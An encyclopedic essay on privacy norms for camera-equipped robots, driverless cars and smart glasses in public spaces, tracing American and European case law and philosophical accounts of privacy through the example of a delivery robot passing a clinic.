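# Privacy Norms for Robots and Camera-Equipped AI Agents in Public Spaces

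## What robots and other camera-equipped agents perceive in public

Privacy norms for robots and other camera-equipped AI agents are the rules, some legal and some only customary, for what a machine in a public place may perceive, store, infer and pass on about the people around it. The main examples of such machines are delivery robots, driverless cars, security robots and camera glasses. All are embodied agents, meaning robots, vehicles or worn devices whose AI perceives its surroundings through cameras or other sensors and acts on what it perceives. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety problems in the field, uses a narrower definition that requires a closed loop of perception, reasoning and physical action. Glasses are a borderline case under that definition because the wearer does most of the acting. The subject is contentious because older privacy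 rules developed around human onlookers and fixed cameras, and under one of the oldest, whatever a person lets others see in public is not private.

Suppose a knee-high, wheeled delivery robot is carrying someone's lunch along a pavement at 10:40 on a Tuesday morning when a man steps out of a clinic. The sign over the door identifies it as an addiction medicine clinic. The robot slows, steers slightly left and rolls on, and the man walks to his bus stop. The encounter lasts about four seconds. The man did not order anything, has no account with the delivery company, and may not have noticed the robot.

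The woman waiting for her lunch is the user. She chose the service and at some point clicked through its terms. The operator is the company that runs the robot and decides what happens to its data. The man is a bystander because the robot perceives him but he neither uses nor runs it, and nobody gave him any terms to refuse. These roles are slightly less distinct with camera glasses. The wearer is the user and, for pictures that stay on the device, also the operator, but once the pictures go to the manufacturer's servers, the manufacturer has a say in what happens to them.

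It can be hard for people in public to tell who operates a robot. In Brookings' *When robots are everywhere, what happens to the data they collect?*, the security researcher Brittany Postnikoff describes trying to find out who was responsible for the assistance robots she met at Incheon airport in South Korea in 2019. She identified two candidates, the airport and the manufacturer LG, but found no privacy policy for the robots from either. She considers a logo on a robot weak evidence of who is responsible for it, since anyone can buy stickers.

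### From sensing to disclosure

Between the man's appearance in the doorway and any harm to him lie up to seven steps.

1. Sensing. Light, laser reflections and sound reach the robot's sensors, which turn them into numbers. At this point the man is a patch of pixels and a cluster of points in space.
2. Detection. Software marks that patch as a person and attaches a distance, and perhaps a category such as adult, child or wheelchair user.
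3. Tracking. Software links the person in one frame to the person in the next, works out his speed and direction, and predicts where he will be in two seconds. He gets a temporary label, something like "person 14". Tracking can also run from place to place, if a second robot two streets away picks up a man in the same coat and the operator's software joins the two sightings. Neither kind requires a name.
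4. Recording. The robot or a server keeps images, or data drawn from them, after the moment has passed.
5. Identification. A person or a program establishes who he is, for instance by face search, which compares his face with a database of photographs.
6. Inference. A person or a program draws a conclusion about him: he is a patient, he is in treatment for addiction. The conclusion may be wrong. He may have been there to mend the boiler.
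7. Disclosure. The image, the name or the conclusion reaches someone else, such as an engineer, a data buyer, his employer, or police officers who ask for the footage.

The last three steps can happen in a different order. "A man left the addiction clinic at 10:40" is an inference even without a name, and someone can add the name a year later. Recording makes that possible. If the robot discards its images at once, anyone who wants to identify the man has four seconds to do it. If the operator keeps them, anyone who holds the file can carry out the remaining steps at any time, including with software that did not exist when the robot drove past.

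Navigation needs the first three steps, and only a few seconds of the third. To avoid hitting the man, the robot has to detect that a person is there and which way he is heading, but it does not need his name.

Machines sometimes need to work out more about people than collision avoidance requires. At the end of November 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, recalled its whole fleet because of two faults. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one fault was that the cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals. To obey these signals, a car has to distinguish a police officer from a pedestrian who is waving. Safe driving therefore sometimes requires software to classify people by role, from their clothes and gestures, as well as detect them, but it does not require identifying the individual officer.

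Recording is the disputed step. A robot can complete a single trip past the clinic without keeping any data, but operators use data from past trips to improve their software, and they want footage when something goes wrong. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026), an announcement from one of the largest delivery-robot companies, counts about 200 million road crossings and describes each one as feeding a "continuous learning loop". Safety is a serious reason for keeping data, since a robot that gets better at predicting pedestrians is less likely to hurt them. But it is a much weaker reason for keeping this man's face together with the address and the time than for keeping examples of people stepping out of doorways. Operators can remove those identifying details to some extent, but Erin Relford, a privacy engineer at Google, warns in an article for the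 IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that people in images and video can remain re-identifiable even after the best anonymization.

### What the sensors pick up, and where the steps run

Cameras capture the most, including faces, clothing and the text on signs, so a single frame can show both a man and the name of the clinic he is leaving. LiDAR builds a three-dimensional cloud of points by timing the return of laser pulses. It cannot capture the text on a sign, and most people could not recognise a friend in a sparse point cloud, but it does record shape and size. Heather (2026) reported in *Delivery Robots Accused Of Scanning Customers’ Faces, Sharing Biometric Data* that two Chicago customers have sued delivery companies, claiming that the robots' cameras and LiDAR measured their faces and hands. Both companies dispute the claim. Radar gives coarse distance and speed. Microphones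 can pick up sirens and customers' questions, as well as the conversation of two people leaving a clinic.

Discussions of privacy should cover positioning equipment, but they rarely do. A delivery robot needs to know where it is to do its job. If it attaches place and time to each frame, anyone with a map can identify the clinic even when its sign is not visible. Relford lists location, street addresses and time among the details that identify people in combination, even when none does so alone.

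Sensing, detection and short-term tracking have to run on the robot. If it depended on a distant server to notice people, it would endanger them whenever the mobile signal dropped. Later steps can run on a server. Feng and colleagues divide embodied systems into four layers: sensors and motors; the operating system and drivers; the algorithms that perceive and plan; and a cloud layer of fleet data, software updates and training infrastructure. They place the privacy-sensitive flows in the cloud layer, which brings together data from many robots and shared AI models. They also note that the lines between layers are logical and need not match physical ones. An operator could therefore use a software update to move a step from the robot to a server without changing how the robot looks to passers-by.

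Robots usually have little storage, as Brookings points out, so footage that an operator wants to keep for months tends to end up on a server. Face search also tends to run on a server, because it needs a large database of photographs. Inference can run on the robot or on a server, depending on the size of the model. Smart glasses have small batteries and processors, so a wearer's question about what is in view often goes through a phone to the manufacturer's servers.

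Remote workers may also see what a robot's cameras capture. Starship describes its robots as crossing roads without active human supervision, but Waymo's expansion calls for teleoperators, who assist vehicles from a distance, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). If a parked van blocks the pavement outside the clinic and the robot calls for help, a remote worker may get live video of the man in the doorway. The robot would then have disclosed his presence to a stranger, possibly in another country, in the course of ordinary navigation. Relford notes that people near a robot often cannot tell whether embedded AI or a remote person is controlling it.

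### How many there are

Most of the figures come from the companies themselves, which do not all count the same thing.

In April 2026 Starship Technologies reported that it had more than 3,000 delivery robots at around 300 locations in eight countries, including more than 65 American university campuses, and that they made over 125,000 road crossings a day. In June Starship Technologies (2026) announced that it would wind down the campus business and concentrate on delivering groceries and hot food in cities, so the April count of locations is out of date. The shift also puts more of the robots on ordinary city streets, where they may pass clinics.

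Its American competitor Serve Robotics had roughly 2,050 robots in 44 cities at the end of March, according to Kataria (2026), in *Serve Robotics’ revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million*. Serve Robotics (2026) reported in August that an average of 792 robots were making deliveries on a given day in the second quarter, including indoor robots, which it added by buying a maker of hospital robots. The daily average is a better guide to how many robots a pedestrian might encounter. Growth forecasts also call for caution. The $26 million in Kataria's headline was the analysts' consensus for 2026 revenue, but a month later the company cut its own guidance to between $9 million and $10 million, citing weak volume from Uber Eats.

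Driverless car fleets are growing faster. Waymo's November recall covered 4,488 vehicles, probably the firmest figure available for its fleet. The company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In March it was providing 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American markets (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). Data from California's regulator show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides there in September 2026, and Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The sensors also work on those empty miles, when everyone they detect is a bystander.

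Security robots are the hardest to count. Knightscope's *CEO Letter · Q1 2026* (2026) claims 434 clients in 42 US states and more than 10,000 "Machines & Agents". *Knightscope, Inc*, edgar.tools' summary of a 2025 filing, shows that the company also sells stationary units, emergency phones and call boxes, so the machine total can't be read as a count of patrolling robots.

Camera glasses far outnumber all the other devices. EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026) reports sales of more than 7 million AI glasses in 2025. UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025* (2026) adds earlier sales to reach a total of around 9 million since the Ray-Ban Meta launched in October 2023. That is roughly 900 pairs for every vehicle or robot in the Waymo, Starship and Serve fleets combined. By October 2026 growth was moderating, according to KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares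 jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*. Sales figures overstate the public's exposure to these cameras, because some pairs go unused and those being worn mostly record when the wearer tells them to, whereas a delivery robot senses continuously while moving.

### How they differ from fixed cameras

In one respect, a fixed camera over the clinic door would be worse for the man's privacy than the robot. The camera would capture every visit he made, while the robot captures him only if it happens to be passing.

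People can find out where a fixed camera is and take another street, and a town can put a sign under it. They can't plan a route to avoid a fleet whose machines go wherever the next order sends them, including side streets where no one would pay to install a camera.

Mobile machines also come close to people and film from unusual heights. A camera on a pole records many hats and shoulders, while one at knee height films up under the hat and straight at a child in a pushchair. Glasses film from the wearer's eye level at conversational distance. They also go indoors, so a wearer can film in the clinic's waiting room, which no delivery robot would reach. Relford adds that a robot can start the encounter itself, whereas people have mostly been used to technology that waits for them to open an app or type an address.

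Delivery robots and driverless cars have purposes other than surveillance, which affects how people behave around them. Postnikoff argues that people are less on guard with robots, especially ones that resemble animals or humans, and cites a 2017 experiment in which students repeatedly let a robot posing as a delivery machine into a locked dormitory, even though some of them realised it could have been carrying a bomb. Regulators also have fewer options than they do with surveillance cameras, which a town can take down, because delivery robots need their cameras to avoid running into people.

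The last difference is that these machines can increasingly interpret what they capture and put it into words. Feng and colleagues describe how models that combine vision, language and action have reshaped how robots perceive and plan. Ordinary footage is tedious to use because someone has to watch it. A model that describes images can reduce the four seconds outside the clinic to one line of text that takes up almost no storage and that anyone with access can search. A person wearing AI glasses can ask about whoever is in front of them. Operators can run the same software on footage from fixed cameras, so this difference is shrinking.

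### Limits on the state and limits on everyone else

Two separate bodies of law apply to what happened outside the clinic. Constitutional rights limit the state. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by police and other officials, and in Europe, the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights primarily binds public authorities. Companies and individuals are subject to privacy torts, which let people sue for wrongs such as intruding on their seclusion or publicising their private lives, and to data protection statutes such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which also covers many public bodies. Illinois has a narrower statute, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to give written notice and get written consent before they collect scans of face or hand geometry, as Oberoi explains in *Lawsuits accuse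 Chicago delivery robot companies*. A delivery company that films the man and keeps the film does not breach the Fourth Amendment unless it is acting for the government. A ruling that police may film a street without a warrant gives the company no defence under the Illinois statute.

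## The rule that what is visible in public is not private

American judges made it a rule of both constitutional law and the privacy torts that what is visible in public is not private. Under this rule, the man who left the addiction clinic has no complaint against the delivery company, whether its robot only steered around him or also kept the footage.

### Where the rule comes from

The tort version of this rule comes mainly from the legal scholar William Prosser. *Privacy* (Prosser, 1960) sorted the American cases into four wrongs: intruding on someone, publicising private facts about them, putting them in a false light, and using their name or likeness for gain. According to a Salem Press encyclopedia of privacy rights, this scheme has guided privacy law ever since.

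Prosser counted prying into a bank account or peering through a window as intrusion, but not watching someone in the street. On a public street, he wrote, a person "has no right to be alone", and a stranger who only follows them commits no wrong. His main authority for this was a Maryland decision from 1896. He thought photographing someone there was no wrong either, because it was "nothing more than making a record" of a sight that anyone present was free to see, and essentially the same as writing a full description. But he thought someone who took a photograph at a hospital bedside would be liable.

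Prosser also considered whether a newspaper could print the picture, using the example of an obscure citizen reeling drunk down the main street in front of a reporter. He thought the man would lose a privacy suit, though he admitted that the cases were not "very conclusive", since most of them also involved the freedom to report news. He also required publicity, so a defendant who told only the plaintiff's employer was usually not liable. If the delivery company sent its footage only to the clinic patient's employer, the patient would lose for two reasons, because the sight was public and the audience was too small.

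The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors that summarises case law, defined the intrusion tort in section 652B of its *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts* (1977). People are liable if they intentionally intrude, "physically or otherwise", on someone's solitude, seclusion or private affairs in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. They need not publish anything. Looking into upstairs windows with binoculars is enough. The clinic scene fails nearly every element of the tort. The operator did not set out to observe this man, a pavement is not seclusion, and few people would call a passing camera highly offensive. The Institute's comments make an exception for things that people keep covered even in public, such as their underwear, which matters for cameras at knee height.

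The constitutional version of the rule comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening and recording device to the outside of a telephone booth that Charles Katz was using to pass on betting information. The government argued that the agents never entered the booth and that, since it was partly glass, anyone could see him inside. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Katz. Both sides of the modern argument can quote Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which said that what a person "knowingly exposes to the public", even at home, "is not a subject of Fourth Amendment protection", but that "what he seeks to preserve as private", even in a place open to the public, "may be constitutionally protected". Although passers-by could see Katz, he had shut the door to keep out what Stewart called "the uninvited ear".

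Later courts adopted the two-part test from Justice John Marshall Harlan's separate opinion. The person must have shown an actual expectation of privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. Harlan thought that people talking in the open could not reasonably expect not to be overheard. So if police rather than a company had filmed the clinic, the man would probably fail the test for his face and for anything he said aloud to a friend at the door. Stewart's word "knowingly" gives him a little room to argue otherwise, because he knew that people on the pavement could see him but may not have known that a machine was recording.

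In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Court applied the rule to a tracking device. Minnesota officers suspected a man of buying chemicals to make drugs, so with the seller's consent they hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a container of chloroform. They followed the container to the house of an accomplice, who drove it on into Wisconsin. When he began making evasive manoeuvres, the officers stopped following by sight, and they lost the signal at about the same time. An hour later, a monitoring device in a helicopter picked up the signal again, now stationary, at Knotts's cabin. The officers watched the cabin intermittently for three days, got a warrant and found a drug laboratory.

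All nine justices agreed that following the beeper was not a search, though only five signed Justice William Rehnquist's reasoning. Petschen, he wrote, had "voluntarily conveyed to anyone who wanted to look" which roads he took, where he stopped and where he ended up. Police learned nothing from the beeper that they could not have seen from a public place. Knotts objected that this reasoning would let police watch any citizen round the clock without a judge knowing. Rehnquist replied that if such "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" occurred, there would be "time enough then" to decide whether different principles applied. In 2006 a federal trial court quoted his rule when it admitted GPS records of a suspect's driving (Constitutional Law Reporter, 2012). That prosecution became *United States v. Jones*, the main source of the mosaic theory, which holds that individually harmless observations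 can together invade privacy.

### From a glance to a recording machine

None of these authorities sets out the full argument for camera-equipped machines, but it is easy to assemble from them:

1. Anyone may look at what is in plain view in a public place.
2. Anyone who may look may also record, because a record only preserves the look.
3. A machine may do whatever a person may do.

Therefore a machine may observe, record and store whatever is visible in public. If this is right, the delivery company may film everyone its robots pass and keep the footage forever.

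The permission to look is the soundest part of the rule, though it has limits that predate robots. Staring at someone on a bus is rude but lawful, and it stays rare partly because the target can stare back or change seats. Following someone is harder to defend, because a series of lawful looks can add up to something unlawful. Even Prosser's footnotes include a 1913 Wisconsin case in which "rough shadowing" that onlookers could see amounted to slander, and every American state now has a stalking law that makes some repeated following a crime.

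Hidden cameras raise a different problem because what is in "plain view" depends on where one looks from. In 2014 the highest court in Massachusetts held that the state's law against secret filming did not cover a man accused of photographing up women's skirts on Boston trolleys. Hardly anyone thought the women had exposed to public view whatever a phone held at shin height could capture, and legislators changed the law within days.

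At the clinic door, though, looking seems fine. Any pedestrian could lawfully have watched the man come out, and a robot has to look at him to avoid hitting him.

The argument starts to fail when it is applied to recording. In 1960, Prosser could reasonably compare a photograph with a written description. Nobody could have got the man's name from a description such as "forties, grey coat, came out at 10:40", or from a photograph without showing it to someone who knew him. Face search can now turn the photograph into a name, but not the description, so a recording can reveal things that looking at him never could.

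Justice Byron White, in his concurrence in *Katz*, offered another reason to treat recording lightly. Anyone who talks to another person already risks having their words memorised and repeated, so they may as well bear the risk of being taped. That reasoning works for a speaker, who chooses his listener, but the man at the clinic chose neither the robot nor the company. Similarly, a hidden camera is worse than a stare because the target has no chance to turn away. People on the pavement can see a robot's cameras but cannot tell whether it is recording.

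Courts have sometimes limited what people do with pictures of public scenes. Prosser mentions a 1941 Ohio case in which a union photographed customers who were in plain view as they crossed its picket line. The court ordered the union not to use the pictures for retaliation.

Another argument is that a machine may do whatever a person may do. Rehnquist supported it in *Knotts* with older cases that had treated a boat's searchlight as no different from a field glass, and automatic telephone switches as the modern version of a human operator. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but objected that the Court had held otherwise in *Katz*, where agents had used a device to aid their senses. Tort law has a similar limit. According to the Digital Media Law Project, a legal guide for online publishers, a court may treat the use of a zoom lens or a very sensitive microphone as an intrusion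 if it was the only way to get the information.

The bigger problem is that tailing people was lawful at a time when it was also difficult and expensive, so there was less need to restrict it. Rehnquist reasoned that a police car could have followed Petschen all the way to the cabin, but police cars did follow him, and they lost him.

A single robot outside the clinic can fairly be compared to a courier who wears a camera and keeps the film, which most people would probably find odd but tolerable. A fleet is more like several thousand such couriers who all hand in their film to the same office every night. No judge in 1960 or 1983 had to decide whether this was lawful, because nobody could have paid for it.

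### The case for keeping the rule

The rule still has a serious defence, the strongest part of which concerns people filming with phones. In October 2007 Simon Glik saw police officers arresting a young man on Boston Common, thought they were using too much force, and filmed them. They arrested him too, and one of the charges was violating the Massachusetts wiretap statute, a privacy law. The charges failed and he sued. The First Circuit (2011), the federal appeals court in Boston, ruled for him and called filming police at work in public a "basic, vital, and well-established liberty" (quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press).

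If the law required consent from everyone in the frame, Glik's video would have been illegal unless an exception covered it. Police officers and other powerful people would have a strong incentive to argue that the exception did not cover recordings of them. Street photography and much news footage would also need exceptions.

This does little to help a delivery company, because the right as the judges stated it covers filming officials doing their public duties, and patients leaving a clinic are not officials. In *Glik v. Cunniffe* the judges also accepted that reasonable restrictions on time, place and manner could limit filming, but they did not specify them. The law professor Margot Kaminski tried to define some of these limits in *Privacy and the Right to Record* (2017). She accepts that the First Amendment covers recording, so a privacy law that restricts it needs a good justification.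 But she argues that recording causes immediate harm, because people behave differently where someone is recording them, and that a legislature may protect particular settings against this. On her approach, a ban on filming at the door of an addiction clinic would seem much more likely to be upheld than a ban on filming in the street.

Another advantage of the rule is clarity. The officers in Petschen could know without legal advice that the road was open to them and the inside of the cabin was not. Under a rule against watching someone "too much", they would have had to guess how much watching a judge would later allow. Operators benefit from clear rules too, but a clear rule need not depend on where public space ends. "Delete footage of bystanders after seven days" is as easy to follow as "film whatever is visible", and arguably easier for a company, which can set a timer.

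The last argument for the rule is that people can't unsee things. Prosser remarked that only a hermit in the desert has complete privacy, and it would be absurd to order pedestrians to forget whom they saw on the way to work. Of the arguments for the rule, this one applies least well to machines, because a robot's operator can have each frame erased once the robot has steered around a pedestrian. But if the company has already trained a model on the footage, deleting the file does not remove what the model learned from it. That seems a reason to decide early what goes into training.

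### Early cracks

American judges noticed problems with the rule long before delivery robots existed. Prosser himself wondered in a footnote about a citizen who relieves himself in the bushes of a public park, and suggested that "a man may still be private in a public place". In 2000 the Alabama Supreme Court decided a similar case, in which investigators checking a workers' compensation claim had videotaped a man urinating in his front yard. He lost his privacy suit because any passer-by could have seen him. A dissenting judge doubted that the yard was public, given its layout and distance from the road.

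The consumer advocate Ralph Nader had more success with his claim. When General Motors learned that he was about to publish *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book attacking its cars, the company allegedly had agents question his acquaintances, tap his telephone and follow him. One agent allegedly followed him into a bank and got close enough to see the denominations of the notes he was withdrawing. The New York Court of Appeals (1970), applying District of Columbia law, agreed with Prosser that merely observing someone in public is no invasion of privacy, but said that surveillance could be so "overzealous" that the victim could sue. A person "does not automatically make public everything he does" by being in a public place, and Nader's presence in a bank gave nobody the right to find out how much money he withdrew. He would have had no claim over this if he had displayed the notes openly.

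The bank example also applies to the clinic. A camera sharp enough to read the appointment card in the man's hand would capture details a casual observer would miss, even though the card was in view.

Judge Charles Breitel, writing for three of the seven judges, went further. He thought a company might invade someone's privacy through "extensive or exhaustive monitoring and cataloguing of acts normally disconnected and anonymous". This is close to the mosaic theory, and it came four decades before *Jones*. The case is limited as a precedent, though, because the judges were deciding only whether the complaint could go ahead and so assumed that Nader's allegations were true. General Motors then settled for $425,000 before a jury heard them.

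A dispute over paper files further weakened the rule. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee asked the FBI for its rap sheets, or criminal histories, on members of the Medico family in Pennsylvania. The correspondent could have got arrest information at local courthouses, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia article *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. In 1989 the Supreme Court nevertheless let the FBI withhold the one sheet still in dispute. The Court saw a vast difference between records scattered over courthouses and police stations and a computerised summary in one place. Schulz, in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, traces to this ruling the idea of practical obscurity, which holds that people have a privacy interest in facts that are open to view but hard to find and put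 together.

Practical obscurity describes the clinic patient's situation well. On an ordinary morning he is protected because the three or four people who see him don't know him and will forget him by lunchtime. Searchable footage with a time and place on every frame removes that protection, even though it shows nothing those people couldn't see.

The decision was about the Freedom of Information Act, the statute under which people request federal records, and it gave nobody a right to sue a company. Tort law took almost the opposite position, since the Supreme Court had held in 1975 that nobody can recover damages for publicity given to facts in public records. Journalists also have good reason to dislike the idea, because an official can use the same argument to hide something embarrassing. A later survey by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press found that courts in five states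 had relied on the ruling to hold that information already public in one place need not be open for another use.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued against the rule in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998). She blamed philosophers as much as lawyers, because most theories of privacy protected only intimate matters. She argued that these theories wrongly assumed that some information about people is public and so subject to no privacy norms, and that a collection of facts cannot violate privacy if no single fact does. One of her examples was Lotus Marketplace: Households, a planned set of discs with names, addresses and buying habits for about 120 million Americans. Much of the data was available elsewhere, but the companies cancelled the product after some 30,000 people complained. Nissenbaum proposed a theory called contextual integrity, in which the norms of the setting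 where information was shared govern where it may go next.

A defender of the rule can answer that public anger fades, and that people who objected to the discs in 1990 may now carry phones that reveal far more about them. This is partly right, but it is also a problem for Harlan's test. If the law protects whatever privacy people reasonably expect, then once everyone is used to robots that film, nobody can reasonably expect not to be filmed, and the law protects less because companies have already done what people feared.

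In *The Public Information Fallacy* (2019), the law professor Woodrow Hartzog argues that people treat "public" as a plain fact when it can mean information that is widely known or easy to get, information that is not private, or information that some authority has declared public. The clinic visit was visible to a few strangers for four seconds, but it was never widely known and no authority declared it public. Anyone who calls it public is therefore mostly asserting that the company may use it, which is the point in dispute.

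### Europe's different starting point

European human rights law never adopted the rule. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees respect for private life, which the European Court of Human Rights interprets to include some of what people do in public. In *Von Hannover v. Germany* (2004), Princess Caroline of Monaco complained about magazine photographs of her shopping, riding and tripping over at a beach club. The German courts had reasoned somewhat as Prosser did, holding that a public figure had to accept such pictures unless she had withdrawn to a secluded place. The European Court disagreed because the pictures only satisfied readers' curiosity and did not contribute to a debate of general interest. Since the photographers worked for private magazines, the ruling also meant that a state can breach Article 8 by failing to protect people from private parties.

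This approach is less predictable, because a photographer in Europe cannot tell from the location alone whether a picture is lawful. In 2012 the princess lost a second case, over a photograph from a skiing holiday, because the accompanying article discussed the illness of her father, Prince Rainier.

*Peck v. United Kingdom* (2003) is much closer to the clinic door example. Late one night in 1995, Geoffrey Peck, who was severely depressed, walked through the centre of Brentwood in Essex with a kitchen knife and tried to kill himself. A council employee watching the street cameras saw the knife and alerted the police, who helped him. The council then released footage and stills to show how useful its cameras were. Newspapers and broadcasters failed to hide his face properly, and people who knew him recognised him.

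The English courts found that the council had acted lawfully, but the Strasbourg court found a breach of Article 8. Peck had been in a public street, but he was not a public figure or taking part in a public event, and the broadcasts exposed him far beyond what a passer-by or security guard would have seen. The judges also said that a camera that only relays the scene does not in itself interfere with private life, but that a systematic or permanent record may. By that standard, a robot whose operator discards every frame immediately is in much the same position as a pedestrian, while a town council that kept months of the robot's footage would have to justify doing so.

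## Whether a machine invades privacy when no person looks

If the delivery robot's operator really discards every frame and nobody at the company ever sees one, it is hard to say what the man outside the addiction clinic could complain about.

### Sifting without reading

The best-known argument that a machine cannot invade privacy on its own comes from Richard Posner, then an American appeals judge. In 2005 he defended Pentagon programmes that searched large amounts of personal data. "Machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy," he wrote in a newspaper article, *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*. He argued that computers first search the data for names, addresses and phone numbers of interest, that a computer "is not a sentient being", and that this sifting keeps most private data from any human reader.

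The argument about sentience is that people lose privacy only to other people. Rueben and Smart (2016) raise the same objection to their own subject, privacy in robotics, noting that animals and inanimate objects do not seem to invade anyone's privacy. A person who undresses in front of a cat, for example, loses no privacy. Posner also makes the fair practical point that if somebody has to search a million emails, most people would rather have software open theirs than a police officer. But the software also determines whose emails the officer reads next, so the search isn't harmless to the people it picks out, some of whom it picks by mistake.

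Philosophers have a more careful version of Posner's view, called the access account, on which people lose privacy only when someone actually gets at the information. Macnish (2016) defended it in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, after Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting phone and internet records in bulk. In his example, a man leaves his diary in a coffee shop and finds it half an hour later on a stranger's table. If she kept it shut, Macnish argues, he lost control of the diary but lost no privacy. If she read it, he lost privacy, even if she never uses what she learned.

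Macnish then adds blackmail to the example. The stranger might read the diary and demand £100,000 to keep quiet. Or she might never open it, but guess from the owner's face that it contains something shameful and demand the money anyway. In the second case the owner keeps his privacy, but he is worse off than if she had read the diary out of curiosity and said nothing.

Macnish agrees with the intelligence agencies about what privacy is, but thinks they may have done people serious harm. He borrows a way of analysing risk from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. While a diary is in its owner's hands, the owner decides what to do with it and is also the one who gains or loses. Once a stranger has it, she decides and gains from selling it, while the owner bears the harm. A delivery company that keeps footage of the clinic door is in the stranger's position, but one that discards the footage no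 longer has anything to sell or lose.

In that article, Macnish assumed a human reader and left open whether a search by software counts as access. If it did, he noted, the agencies had grossly violated privacy even by his own definition. He has since argued that it does not count, because a system that cannot understand information cannot diminish anyone's privacy. That argument is easier to make about keyword searches than about AI models that describe pictures.

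### Losing control without being seen

The main rival is the control account, on which people lose privacy when they can no longer decide who has access to information about them. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) traces this view to Alan Westin, who in the 1960s relaxed "no access" to "no access without permission". The philosopher Julie Inness, the control account's most thorough defender, imagines seeing a peeping Tom at her bedroom window and hiding under the bed before he sees her. She thinks he has already invaded her privacy by making her hide. Macnish replies that the man violates a private space by looking in, but that making her hide is a different wrong.

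The simple form of the control account counts too many things as privacy violations. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a neighbour who invents an X-ray device that sees through walls. You lose control over who can look at you as soon as he invents it, but he does not violate your right to privacy until he points it at your house.

*Too Much Info* (Mainz and Uhrenfeldt 2020) tries to save the account by narrowing what "control" means. You have negative control over information if you can stop anyone who tries to get it. You have republican control only if nobody has the ability to get it. Thomson's neighbour destroys your republican control by building the device, but you keep negative control because he has not yet tried to look. On the paper's definition, someone violates your right to privacy if and only if an act they are responsible for causes you to involuntarily lose negative control over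 personal information.

This also gives them a different explanation of the diary. They agree that the stranger did nothing wrong, but say this is because the owner forgot the diary rather than because she left it shut. They support this with a case in which a storm blows a diary out of someone's bag and it lands open on the pavement. A pedestrian can't help reading a few lines as he picks it up, so he has had access to its contents without anyone violating the owner's privacy.

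Mainz and Uhrenfeldt describe a case in which Smith secretly taps Jones's phone but hears nothing, because Jones is away for several months and nobody uses it. They think Smith has clearly violated Jones's right to privacy, which the access account cannot explain. The example is persuasive, but perhaps only because people condemn Smith's attempt to eavesdrop, just as they condemn a burglar who finds the safe empty, even though he stole nothing.

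Critics have also objected that a violation need not involve any loss of negative control. A neighbour who watches a woman through binoculars seems to wrong her, even though she keeps negative control because she could draw her curtains. Björn Lundgren's *How We Can Make Sense of Control-Based Intuitions for Limited Access Conceptions* keeps the idea that privacy is about access and draws on Sven Ove Hansson's view that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, though good reasons can override it. On this account, someone who collects your data without reading it may wrong you by exposing you to risk. The debate is ongoing, and in 2026 Lundgren published again on how a person could violate the right to privacy without reducing anyone's privacy.

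In the case of the man at the clinic, the two camps differ mainly over stored footage. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt hold that an agency undermines people's control as soon as their information is in its database, even if no employee ever looks. By that reasoning, a company that stores the clinic footage would undermine the man's control, unless he gave it up by walking outside. They discuss a couple who shout at each other with the windows open and so, according to the philosopher Adam Moore, waive their right to privacy against people in the street. The couple could have shut the windows, but the man could not leave the clinic without using the pavement.

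If the robot discards everything, though, both accounts seem to clear the company. It has neither learned anything about the man nor tried to.

### Thomson's doubt about the right itself

In *The Right to Privacy* (1975), Thomson argued that the right to privacy is a cluster of other rights, chiefly over people's property and their own bodies, rather than a distinct right. Someone who X-rays your safe to look at a picture inside violates a right you have as the picture's owner. Someone who tortures you to learn a secret violates your right not to be hurt. One can explain both wrongs without mentioning privacy. T. M. Scanlon replied the same year that these rights have a common source in people's interest in being free from certain kinds of intrusion.

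Thomson held that you can violate someone's rights by looking at them or listening to them, but never simply by knowing a fact about them. On her view, whether the robot can know anything matters much less than whether the company has done something to the man that violates his rights. She thought people have a right not to be looked at but waive it easily, for instance by going out with their faces uncovered. The man has probably waived it against a passing glance, and presumably also against a camera the robot uses to avoid hitting him. Whether he has also waived a right against being filmed is less clear, and we can't settle that with Thomson's method without first deciding whether there is such a right.

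### The perfect voyeur and the old lady at the window

*Privacy and perfect voyeurism* (2009), by the philosopher Tony Doyle, defines perfect voyeurism as covert watching or listening that nobody discovers or publicises. For example, a man might watch his neighbour through a gap in her blind for years, take no pictures, tell nobody and die without affecting her life. Unlike the listener in the wiretap case, he learns a great deal, and on the access account she loses a lot of privacy. Doyle argues that the man does nothing wrong, but that a voyeur who is found out can do grave harm and should then be punished severely.

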